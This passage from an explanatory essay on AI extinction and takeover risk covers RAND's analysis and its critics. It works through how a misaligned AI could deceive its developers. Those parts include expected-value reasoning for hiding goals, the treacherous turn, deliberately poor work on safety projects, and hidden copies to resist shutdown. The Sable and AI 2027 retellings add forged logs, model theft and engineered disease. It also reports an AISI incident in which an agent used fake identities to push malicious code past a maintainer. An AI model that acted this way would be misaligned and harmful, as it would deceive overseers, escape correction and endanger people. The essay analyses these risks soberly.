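The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, argues that this focus on killing everyone directly is RAND's central mistake. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its reply, points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem hopeless. By its figures, the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, about 0.013%, and led the country to surrender. The same share of eight billion people would be roughly a million deaths, whereas even a 99.99% lethal disease would fall short of extinction.

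The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A reply in the post's comments adds that the AI would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's results as an estimate of the whole risk. An AI that already ruled the world would control the physical systems. It would have less need to hide, and it could order people to do things it would otherwise have to persuade them to do. It could keep human workers alive until they had built the robots that would replace them, and then search for remote communities without time pressure. Of RAND's four requirements, only having the objective of causing extinction would be as hard to meet as before.

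Another commenter replies that the Observatory has changed its argument, because taking control would not make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. That is true at first, since a surrender adds no warheads to the stockpile. But a ruler with time and factories could build the larger arsenal that Geist described.

The Dutch example is much weaker as a measure of how many deaths a takeover would require, because multiplying the Dutch ratio by the world's population leaves out the military circumstances. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for several days before the bombing. The bombing led to surrender because German soldiers were ready to occupy the country and German aircraft could bomb other cities. An AI would need its own equivalent of those soldiers and aircraft, so RAND's question about physical control also applies at this earlier stage. The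 Dutch surrender did not make Britain surrender, and the occupation ended after five years because armies elsewhere kept fighting.

The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most of the population to live. People who knew that surrender would lead to extinction would not have this reason to stop fighting, although an AI might hide its plans from them. But the occupation supports the Observatory's claim about what control makes possible, because the Nazis then murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done from the air.

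An AI would also need a secure hold on power to take its time. If it had to put down rebellions or compete with other AIs, it might not have billions of years, or even ten years. The Observatory has therefore shown that extinction could be much easier after a takeover, but not that a takeover would be easy or permanent. Part of its argument is about takeover itself, which it calls the most important existential threat from AI. RAND did not set out to study takeover, and people can survive one.

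### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that humans already know about. Stuart Russell makes the same point in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* by comparing humans to chimpanzees, who probably couldn't give all the right answers if asked how humans could wipe them out. Similarly, someone listing the dangers to civilisation in 1900 would not have included nuclear weapons.

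Critics consider the appeal to unknown methods unfair. One of the Observatory's commenters says that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that anyone who disagrees with RAND should begin by naming a method it missed. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, written by a professor, calls the appeal a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do.

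The critics are right that nobody can assess an unnamed method. Even if RAND had studied thirty methods and found them all impossible, someone could still suggest a thirty-first. That is a reason not to estimate the risk at zero, but it gives no basis for deciding how much higher the estimate should be.

Once someone names a method, others can examine it. Russell suggests that a future AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere. The atmosphere contains roughly a million billion tonnes of oxygen, millions of times the mass of the greenhouse gases in RAND's third case. Any method would also have to reach people in submarines, polar stations and remote valleys. A superintelligence might find ways around these difficulties, but it would still have to obtain the energy and materials it needed.

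The Observatory admits that its own scenarios are speculative and that calculation would do little to settle them, but it still calls RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident". That criticism is fair if the conclusion covers every possible AI and method, but less fair to the report itself, which could not rule out pathogens and found that greenhouse gases pose a real extinction threat.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and says it would be irresponsible. RAND's physical analysis can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much extinction risk someone would accept for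 those benefits.

### Why an accident would probably leave survivors

Vermeer writes that none of his RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war could start by accident, but the team expects it to leave survivors. A pandemic could also start by accident, but to kill everyone, someone would have to deliberately hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves. Extinction through warming would require making a few hundred megatons of the most dangerous greenhouse gases and hiding them from inspectors, which a company would not do unknowingly.

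*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues, more generally, that an AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left. The paper uses *F* for the harmful process and *Q* for the chance of avoiding extinction if *F* happens, so the chance of extinction after *F* is 1 − *Q*. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of causing civilisation to collapse and that one such collapse in a hundred would leave no survivors. *Q* is then 99%, and the chance of extinction by this route is 0.2%.

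Nobody can work out the value of *Q* from experience. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. This leaves deep uncertainty, so a high value of *Q* is a reasonable judgment rather than an established fact.

Killing everyone by accident is difficult, which makes extinction less likely from any slow, unplanned harm, including information degradation. In the town whose residents could no longer check whether their water was safe, nobody was trying to kill them. If people everywhere lost the ability to check such information, governments might make terrible mistakes, and a false report might even start a nuclear war. According to RAND's analysis, some people would survive that war. Extinction would then require someone to deliberately kill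 the survivors, or a later disaster to kill a population that had become too small and weak to withstand it.

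## How a misaligned superintelligence could use deception

According to RAND, an AI would need several capabilities to wipe out humanity, including the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its plans long enough to succeed. It would need these two mainly at the start, while people could still switch it off and it relied on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Once nobody could stop it, it would have little reason to deceive anyone.

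### Why a weak system would have a reason to lie

Staying in operation and keeping its final goal intact are instrumental goals for almost any system, but a system weaker than its developers can't protect either by force. Suppose a misaligned AI values gaining control of the world at 100 and being discovered and retrained by its developers at 0. If it reveals its goal, it gets 0. Hiding its goal with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 10, so on these numbers it does better by lying even if it will probably be caught.

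Rewarding honesty would change when lying is worthwhile. If the developers promised a reward to any AI that confessed, and the AI valued that reward at 20, lying would be worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 20%. But the AI might not believe the promise, because the developers could retrain it as soon as it confessed.

The argument assumes that the AI understands that people could change it and, unlike Stockfish, cares about what happens after its current task.

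A system could also learn to deceive without working any of this out. If human raters can't tell a finished task from one that only looks finished, training rewards both equally. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of the next few years of AI, describes a model that flatters its users and covers up its failures for this reason. Its developers train it to be honest and catch it lying less and less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

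### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and then, once strong enough, strikes without warning and pursues its own goal. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and investigators trace each accident to a machine's poor judgment. Cleverer machines have fewer accidents, so the public concludes that cleverer machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in a closed computer environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out.

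Better judgment prevents accidents caused by poor judgment, but it also lets an AI with the wrong goal recognize when cooperation is no longer useful.

*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes between an AI's ability to take what it wants by force and its ability to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. Gaining either ability could lead the AI to stop pretending to be aligned. It might learn to resist shutdown first, for example by hiding copies of itself on computers its developers didn't know about. It could then survive discovery but not yet win a conflict, so it might keep pretending for some time after its developers had lost the power to correct it.

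An AI could carry out a treacherous turn even if it didn't care about its own survival. Bostrom imagines one that expects its developers to replace it with a similar system that has the same goal. It might break down on purpose, in a way that makes the engineers who examine it think they have learned something reassuring. They would then trust the next system more, and it would pursue the same goal.

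The AI also doesn't have to lie from the beginning. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money, so it does these things without pretence. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor can still stop it, it has a reason to keep quiet until he can't. Tests of the earlier system could not have detected this plan because it did not yet exist.

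Repeating a safety test does little to detect a misaligned AI that is good at pretending to be aligned. Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 60 are aligned, 20 are misaligned and bad at pretending, and 20 are misaligned and good at it. If a test catches only the 20 bad pretenders, 80 systems pass, and each has a 75% chance of being aligned. Running the same test a thousand more times doesn't change that figure, because the good pretenders pass every time.

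If an AI could fake every test, its behaviour could not refute this theory, since good behaviour fits the theory as well as bad behaviour does. But researchers can also examine what goes on inside a system and study systems too weak to fake well, and they have already caught existing models in simple deceptions. If deceptive skill arrives gradually, the first AIs to attempt something serious may fail in ways that people notice. "Without warning" is therefore the least secure part of Bostrom's account, because it requires an AI that recognises it is a poor liar and waits.

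### What deception could do at each stage

A misaligned AI would first have to deceive its developers. To do so, it would need to understand what they hoped to see and recognise when they were testing it. If it succeeded, it would stay in operation, gain wider access and perhaps be asked to design its successor. It might also hide how capable it was, because developers take more precautions with a stronger system.

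Developers would have advantages over someone interrogating a human spy. In *AI 2027*, the developers ask a model to judge the same plan twice, wiping its memory in between, and say first that the plan is their own and then that it is a competitor's. They also stage fake opportunities to misbehave, such as telling the model that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. A clever AI might suspect a trap, but if it couldn't tell fake opportunities from real ones, it would have to pass up both.

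Outside the company, an AI without a body would need people to sign leases, receive deliveries and repair machines. It could pay them through what looked like an ordinary business. Most of them could do honest work without ever learning whom they served, just as a warehouse worker may know nothing about the firm that rents the warehouse. Some could also legally own things on the AI's behalf. Each recruit would make the AI more powerful but also increase the risk of exposure. Payments leave records, banks and tax offices ask who owns a company, and workers might insist on meeting the boss or compare notes with each other.

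A misaligned superintelligence could forge messages or records to get people to do things they would refuse if they knew who was asking, or to shift the blame for something it had done. A forged message would have to reach its victim through a channel the victim trusted and fit what the victim already knew. A phone call to the supposed sender or a paper copy of the original record might expose the forgery.

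Stuart Russell told AFP that a future AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, including by hacking into early warning systems", as Prothom Alo reported, though he stressed that such fears do not concern current systems. A false warning alone may not be enough to start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported five American missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A superintelligence might know to fake a larger attack, but it would also have to forge matching evidence from radar stations and other sources, and keep the two governments from reaching each other by phone.

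Leaders who distrust each other are less likely to join forces against an AI. To turn them against each other, the AI would need private contact with at least two of them and a good idea of what each one feared. It might not have to lie. If two countries are both building weapons, the AI can tell each the truth about the other and offer to help it keep up. Each government then gives the AI more power because it fears the other. The two sides could protect themselves by talking directly and comparing what their advisers have told them, but this becomes harder as their fear grows.

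An AI could reach far more people if it filtered their news, ranked their search results and answered their questions. It could leave out a warning or put it on the tenth page of results while showing only true sentences, which would make the deception hard to catch by checking facts. A researcher could ask several assistants the same question and compare their answers, but this would reveal nothing if they all ran on the same model. The AI would also need people to have already given it this role, which they might do because it was convenient.

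### Deceiving a few people or flooding everyone

Targeted deception depends on its victims trusting a source, and flooding public channels with falsehoods destroys that trust. Suppose an AI imitates the voice of a power company's director and phones an engineer with an instruction. The deception works because she trusts the director's voice. If the AI had also filled the internet with ten thousand fake recordings of company directors, the engineer would have heard about them, and she would hang up and call the director back.

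An AI would have reason to prefer targeted deception when it needed a particular person to do a particular thing without anyone else noticing, which describes most of what a weak AI would have to do. Flooding communication channels with false information would be more useful for stopping people from acting together. If a whistleblower had published real evidence of the AI's plans, a hundred fake leaks might keep people arguing about which to believe. Flooding would also do the AI less harm once it no longer needed the channels it was ruining.

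Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that AI will be able to "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also named biological viruses and cyberattacks, and said there were countless other ways an AI could get rid of humans. Chaos alone would probably leave survivors, and causing it could be a serious mistake for an AI that still needed people to run its power stations.

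Flooding public channels with fakes would also put people on their guard. *Risks from AI persuasion* lists possible defences, including ways for people to verify that they are talking to a human and AI systems that flag manipulative content. People who adopted these defences against crude fakes might then catch a more careful one. A patient deceiver might therefore want public channels to stay fairly reliable, and might even help clean up other people's disinformation.

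The two methods could work together if people trusted the AI more than any other source. People who could no longer check claims for themselves might ask their assistant what was true, so the flood would increase the influence of the assistant's private advice. This would fail if people blamed AI for the flood and stopped trusting their assistants too.

### The story of Sable

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells it chapter by chapter. The story begins when a company named Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. During the night, before any deception occurs, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that the company's monitoring software can't interpret.

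Sable then works out that it could achieve more if it escaped the company's control, and it starts to deceive the company. It proves some modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's explanation that this proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". Sable also repeats certain thoughts while it works so that the next round of training will strengthen them. The engineers are pleased with the results and unknowingly train later copies to conceal their abilities and cooperate with one another.

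Galvanic sells access to Sable to large companies. Copies of Sable steal the file containing the model and secretly run it on 2,000 chips. They replace Galvanic's next product, a smaller model called Sable-mini, with their own version and alter the logs to hide the change. Over the next two months, Sable-mini befriends lonely people, swindles others and earns wages as a remote worker, using computer-generated video to pass job interviews. A human go-between houses its robots in a barn. After another three months, Sable focuses mainly on rival AI companies. It damages them by creating scandals and turning researchers against their employers, though it can't reach some military laboratories whose computers have no outside connections.

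Because a rival AI might still appear, Sable arranges the release of an engineered disease that causes cancer. A researcher takes the blame. He says that his AI suggested the work, but the logs show the AI repeatedly warning him against it, presumably because Sable forged them. Sable-mini can design a cure for each patient, so people come to depend on it and give it every available chip, unaware that Sable caused the disease. A tenth of the world's people die within six months, and robots take over their jobs.

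Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its goals and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people or needs to deceive them. Everyone dies, either because Sable kills them or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Almost all the deception therefore happens before Sable is a superintelligence. For about three years, Sable could still lose, so it has to keep banks, employers and investigators from working out what it is doing. The story also gives Sable abilities that today's leading models lack, such as thinking as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. AI in Context left these abilities out of its video of the story because it thought more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

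The story is an illustration, and according to the study guide, only its ending is meant as a real prediction. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, explains that the scenario was deliberately made slow and comprehensible. The story could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have removed the need for most of the lying. A flaw in one of Sable's schemes therefore does not refute the book's argument, but the story also gives no evidence that any of the schemes would work.

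### The "race" ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain refuses to slow down because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The team aimed for accuracy but compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They call the story one of many possible futures, and its details are illustrative. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that could do everything people can, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

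| Date in the story | What happens | What people wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, does deliberately poor work on the few safety projects that could expose it, and researchers who find signs of this write a memo | At first, that it is doing its best |
| October 2027 | Someone leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | That a few quick fixes have dealt with the problem |
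| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees | That Agent-4's research is too complicated to explain |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials | That its advice serves them |
| 2028 | Agent-5 warns American generals about Chinese weapons, while Chinese AIs give the same kind of warning in Beijing | That each country's AI is on its side |
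| 2029 | The two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1 | That it will look after both nations |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones | That years of good behaviour have shown it to be safe |

Unlike Sable, Agent-4 gets caught. It does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to the model, almost as if it had been using part of its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for it. But these probes also raise false alarms, and no single piece of evidence is conclusive. The committee's vote would have been a tie if one member had switched sides. The turning point therefore depends more on how people respond to weak evidence of danger, which they have a strong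 reason to ignore, than on how well the AI lies.

Most of what Agent-5 tells officials is also good advice. It runs the economy well and explains complicated issues better than any human. It mainly conceals its purpose, so an official who checked its individual claims could find nearly all of them correct. The story also includes some flooding that works against the AI. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against the technology, and they add to the public anger after the leak.

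### How far persuasion could go

The main objection is that intelligence does not bring unlimited power over other people's minds. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a version in which a friend of its author compares power to an efficient market. Investors rarely find an obvious bargain because someone else has usually bought it already, and easy ways to gain power by talking should be just as rare. People also adapt, so a population that has heard about one fraud watches for the next.

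The essay replies that Lenin and Hitler took control of whole countries with only human abilities, and that an AI could choose human proxies and help them do the same. Luck mattered in both cases, but an AI could back many people and then concentrate on those who made progress. If each proxy independently had a 1% chance of success, backing 100 would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. However, their chances would not be independent, because they would compete for some of the same followers, and an investigator who caught one might trace the money to the rest.

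The essay also cites people who have wrecked their lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Harming oneself is also very different from doing months of competent, secret work, which an AI would need from an accomplice.

One commenter suggested that superhuman persuasion may come long after superhuman mathematics, because natural selection has shaped humans to persuade each other but hardly at all to prove theorems. But the commenter wondered whether this was wrong, since language models already write persuasive arguments. Another pointed out that persuasion involves more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, which a chatbot can't easily copy. A third replied that an AI could use video and sound, or persuade a charismatic person to help.

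*AI 2027* avoids much of this dispute because it does not assume that a superintelligence could persuade any person of any claim. Its superintelligence, Agent-5, does ordinary lobbying, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already want to beat China and believe that their AI is probably safe. Even stubborn officials would not hinder an AI that wants them to continue what they are doing.

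Institutions offer better protection than individual stubbornness because they can require several people to approve a decision. Suppose four officials must sign an order, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a forgery. If they check independently, a forgery gets past all four only 24% of the time. If they all rely on the AI assistant that forged the order to tell them whether it is genuine, their checks provide no protection. The protection depends on keeping some checks that do not rely on the AI, even when the AI is faster and usually right.

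Other AIs could provide such a check if they were honest. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system DeepCent-2 is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. It makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. A misaligned AI has a reason to stay silent, since exposing one AI's lies could lead people to examine all the others. But each AI in such a deal would have to trust another that it knows to be deceptive.

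The story makes a secret deal between AIs easier by giving each country one dominant AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. With more AIs, the deal would have to include more of them, and a single aligned AI could reveal it. People would then have to believe that AI over all the others, which would be harder where public trust was already low.

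## What experiments show about AI persuasion and deception

No superintelligence exists, so researchers can only test how well today's AI systems persuade people. They have had many thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots and checked whether the participants changed their minds. There is less evidence about deception. The clearest case came up unexpectedly in July 2026, when an AI agent working on a computer security puzzle invented several people to put pressure on a real programmer.

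### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with proven human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

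| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI beat every group of people, even though they had good reasons to try hard and some had prepared extensively. The tournament began with 1,154 contestants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The researchers also estimated each person's ability separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 people matched AI's average, though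 the method pulls unusual individual results towards the group's.

Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

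The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, doing no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds. The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by supplying more material, rather than through any special insight into the person it was talking to. But the test changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

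Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to keep or give away, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

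The set-up suited AI in some ways. Every conversation took place in text, where fast writing is an advantage, and the researchers blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers. Participants had also agreed to take part and were talking to strangers. A friend, a family doctor or a salesperson sitting across a table might do better against AI than these experts did. Outsiders can't fully check what the AI said. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that funded the work, does not allow the release of most transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

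### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study that *Science* published later that year, tested what makes AI models persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Several other changes also made models more persuasive, but often less accurate.

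| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
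| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, added to openly available models | 2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |

Giving a model personal information about its listener increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, which is surprisingly little given that many people fear AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. Picking the best reply raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model from 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a leading AI company.

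The most persuasive combination of these settings shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain its persuasiveness, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making many claims. A model may run short of true facts and continue with false ones, which misinforms the listener but is not necessarily deception.

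Later experiments support the main result but complicate the explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found them about as persuasive as political campaign videos. Three members of that team repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) and found that AI was more persuasive than the videos. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with AI raised it by 20.3. Some of that gap may come from the format, since the typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot,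 far more than anyone can say in a minute.

Instructing models to use facts was very effective in the British study. In this first American experiment, it made little difference to three of the four models and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the models' effects on people's attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. Arguing with information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. This matters for the takeover stories, where an AI may need someone to sign a lease or approve an order. The charity experiment shows that AI can prompt a small action, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than committing a crime for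 a stranger.

### What a shift of a few points means

In the 2026 experiments, a conversation with an AI shifted opinions by an average of 12.9 points among the people the researchers later recontacted. A shift of that size would move someone who rates a policy at 40 out of 100, mildly against it, to about 53, mildly in favour. By the follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, only 1.9 points of the shift remained, which would put that person back at about 42. The human persuaders' average effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

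A shift that hardly matters to one person can matter across a population. If a million people had ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all of them had the conversation and kept a shift of 1.9 points, about 19,000 would cross from opposing the policy to supporting it, enough to decide a close referendum. If only 1% had the conversation, about 190 would cross. Real opinions are not spread this evenly, and an average shift of 1.9 points could also come from a few people changing a great deal while many did not change at all.

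Opinions about well-known candidates move less. Before the 2024 American presidential election, the psychologists David Rand and Gordon Pennycook and their colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that favoured one side. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, though they might tip an election with many undecided voters. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so a hidden attempt might work better or worse.

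Other studies also found that effects fade but last beyond the day of the conversation. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2025 American study, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment with about fifty people in which a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still present two weeks later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an AI tutor that at first corrected false beliefs better than a textbook but had lost much of its lead two months later.

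All these figures come from one conversation or a few short ones. People can talk to the same assistant every day for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or level off, or whether people tire of the subject.

### Getting people to listen

Researchers can pay people to talk to an AI in a laboratory, but a political campaign has to find willing listeners. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to find them through advertisements on Meta's social networks, which offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, fewer than 1% had a conversation in which they said at least two things, for a total of 73 conversations. In the team's survey experiment, talking to the AI led about five extra people in every hundred to support the policy five weeks later. If the 73 conversations worked equally well, the advertisements won about four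 supporters who still backed the policy after five weeks.

The team estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each person it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The researchers got the $100 figure by assuming that a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among the twelve experts they consulted. The middle guess, 14%, would reduce the cost of video to about $7, making it much cheaper than the chatbot. They made no similar reduction for the chatbot's effect, even though people who reach it through an advertisement may be less attentive than people taking a paid survey.

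An AI that already has an audience is less limited by the need to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. A company that wanted to influence these users, or a misaligned system inside a popular assistant, would not have to buy advertisements. But most people open an assistant for help with something of their own, so the AI would have to bring its message into a conversation about a recipe or a tax form without annoying the user or attracting journalists' attention. These experiments did not test whether any system can do that.

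Telling people that they are talking to an AI may do little to protect them from being persuaded. In one of the American experiments, the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it persuaded both groups equally well. An AI would therefore gain little by hiding what it is in a political argument, but it would gain more when it needed someone's trust as a colleague, a customer or a member of a community.

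### An agent that invented people

AISI watched an AI attempt this in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which AI agents, models that work through a task on their own over many steps, had to solve a computer security challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to see the most they could do.

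In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the puzzle by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who must approve any changes, and used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no sign of real-world harm.

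Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception arose because the agent kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. This is close to what Bostrom's theory of instrumental goals predicts, since inventing people was a means to an unrelated goal. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, which probably pushed the agents towards stranger solutions. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

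According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. If it thought the whole internet was part of the puzzle, it was more like someone bluffing in a game than a con artist. That would make its motives less sinister, but it would not have changed the maintainer's position.

AISI counted 19 forbidden actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included a forbidden action. These counts aren't a useful estimate of how often models deceive, because not all the actions were deceptions, most belonged to one agent's long effort, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also created unusual conditions by removing filters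 and not explicitly telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public account comes mainly from AISI, which declined an interview with Scientific American but plans to have METR, an independent research group, review the incident.

The agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set, and it made its attempt while people could still stop it, so the episode was not a treacherous turn. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, and they shut everything down within about an hour of the alert. The episode gives some support to Carlsmith's expectation that less capable systems will cause alarming incidents before any system can take over. But the protection was weak. The security team had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and AISI says human vigilance narrowly prevented the worst outcomes.

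Developers have tightened their precautions since then. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes stricter isolation for the company's models, monitoring of everything they do during internal use, and a safety evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its permitted limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The improved behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if evaluators can see less of how the model reaches its decisions.

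### From a conversation to a whole society

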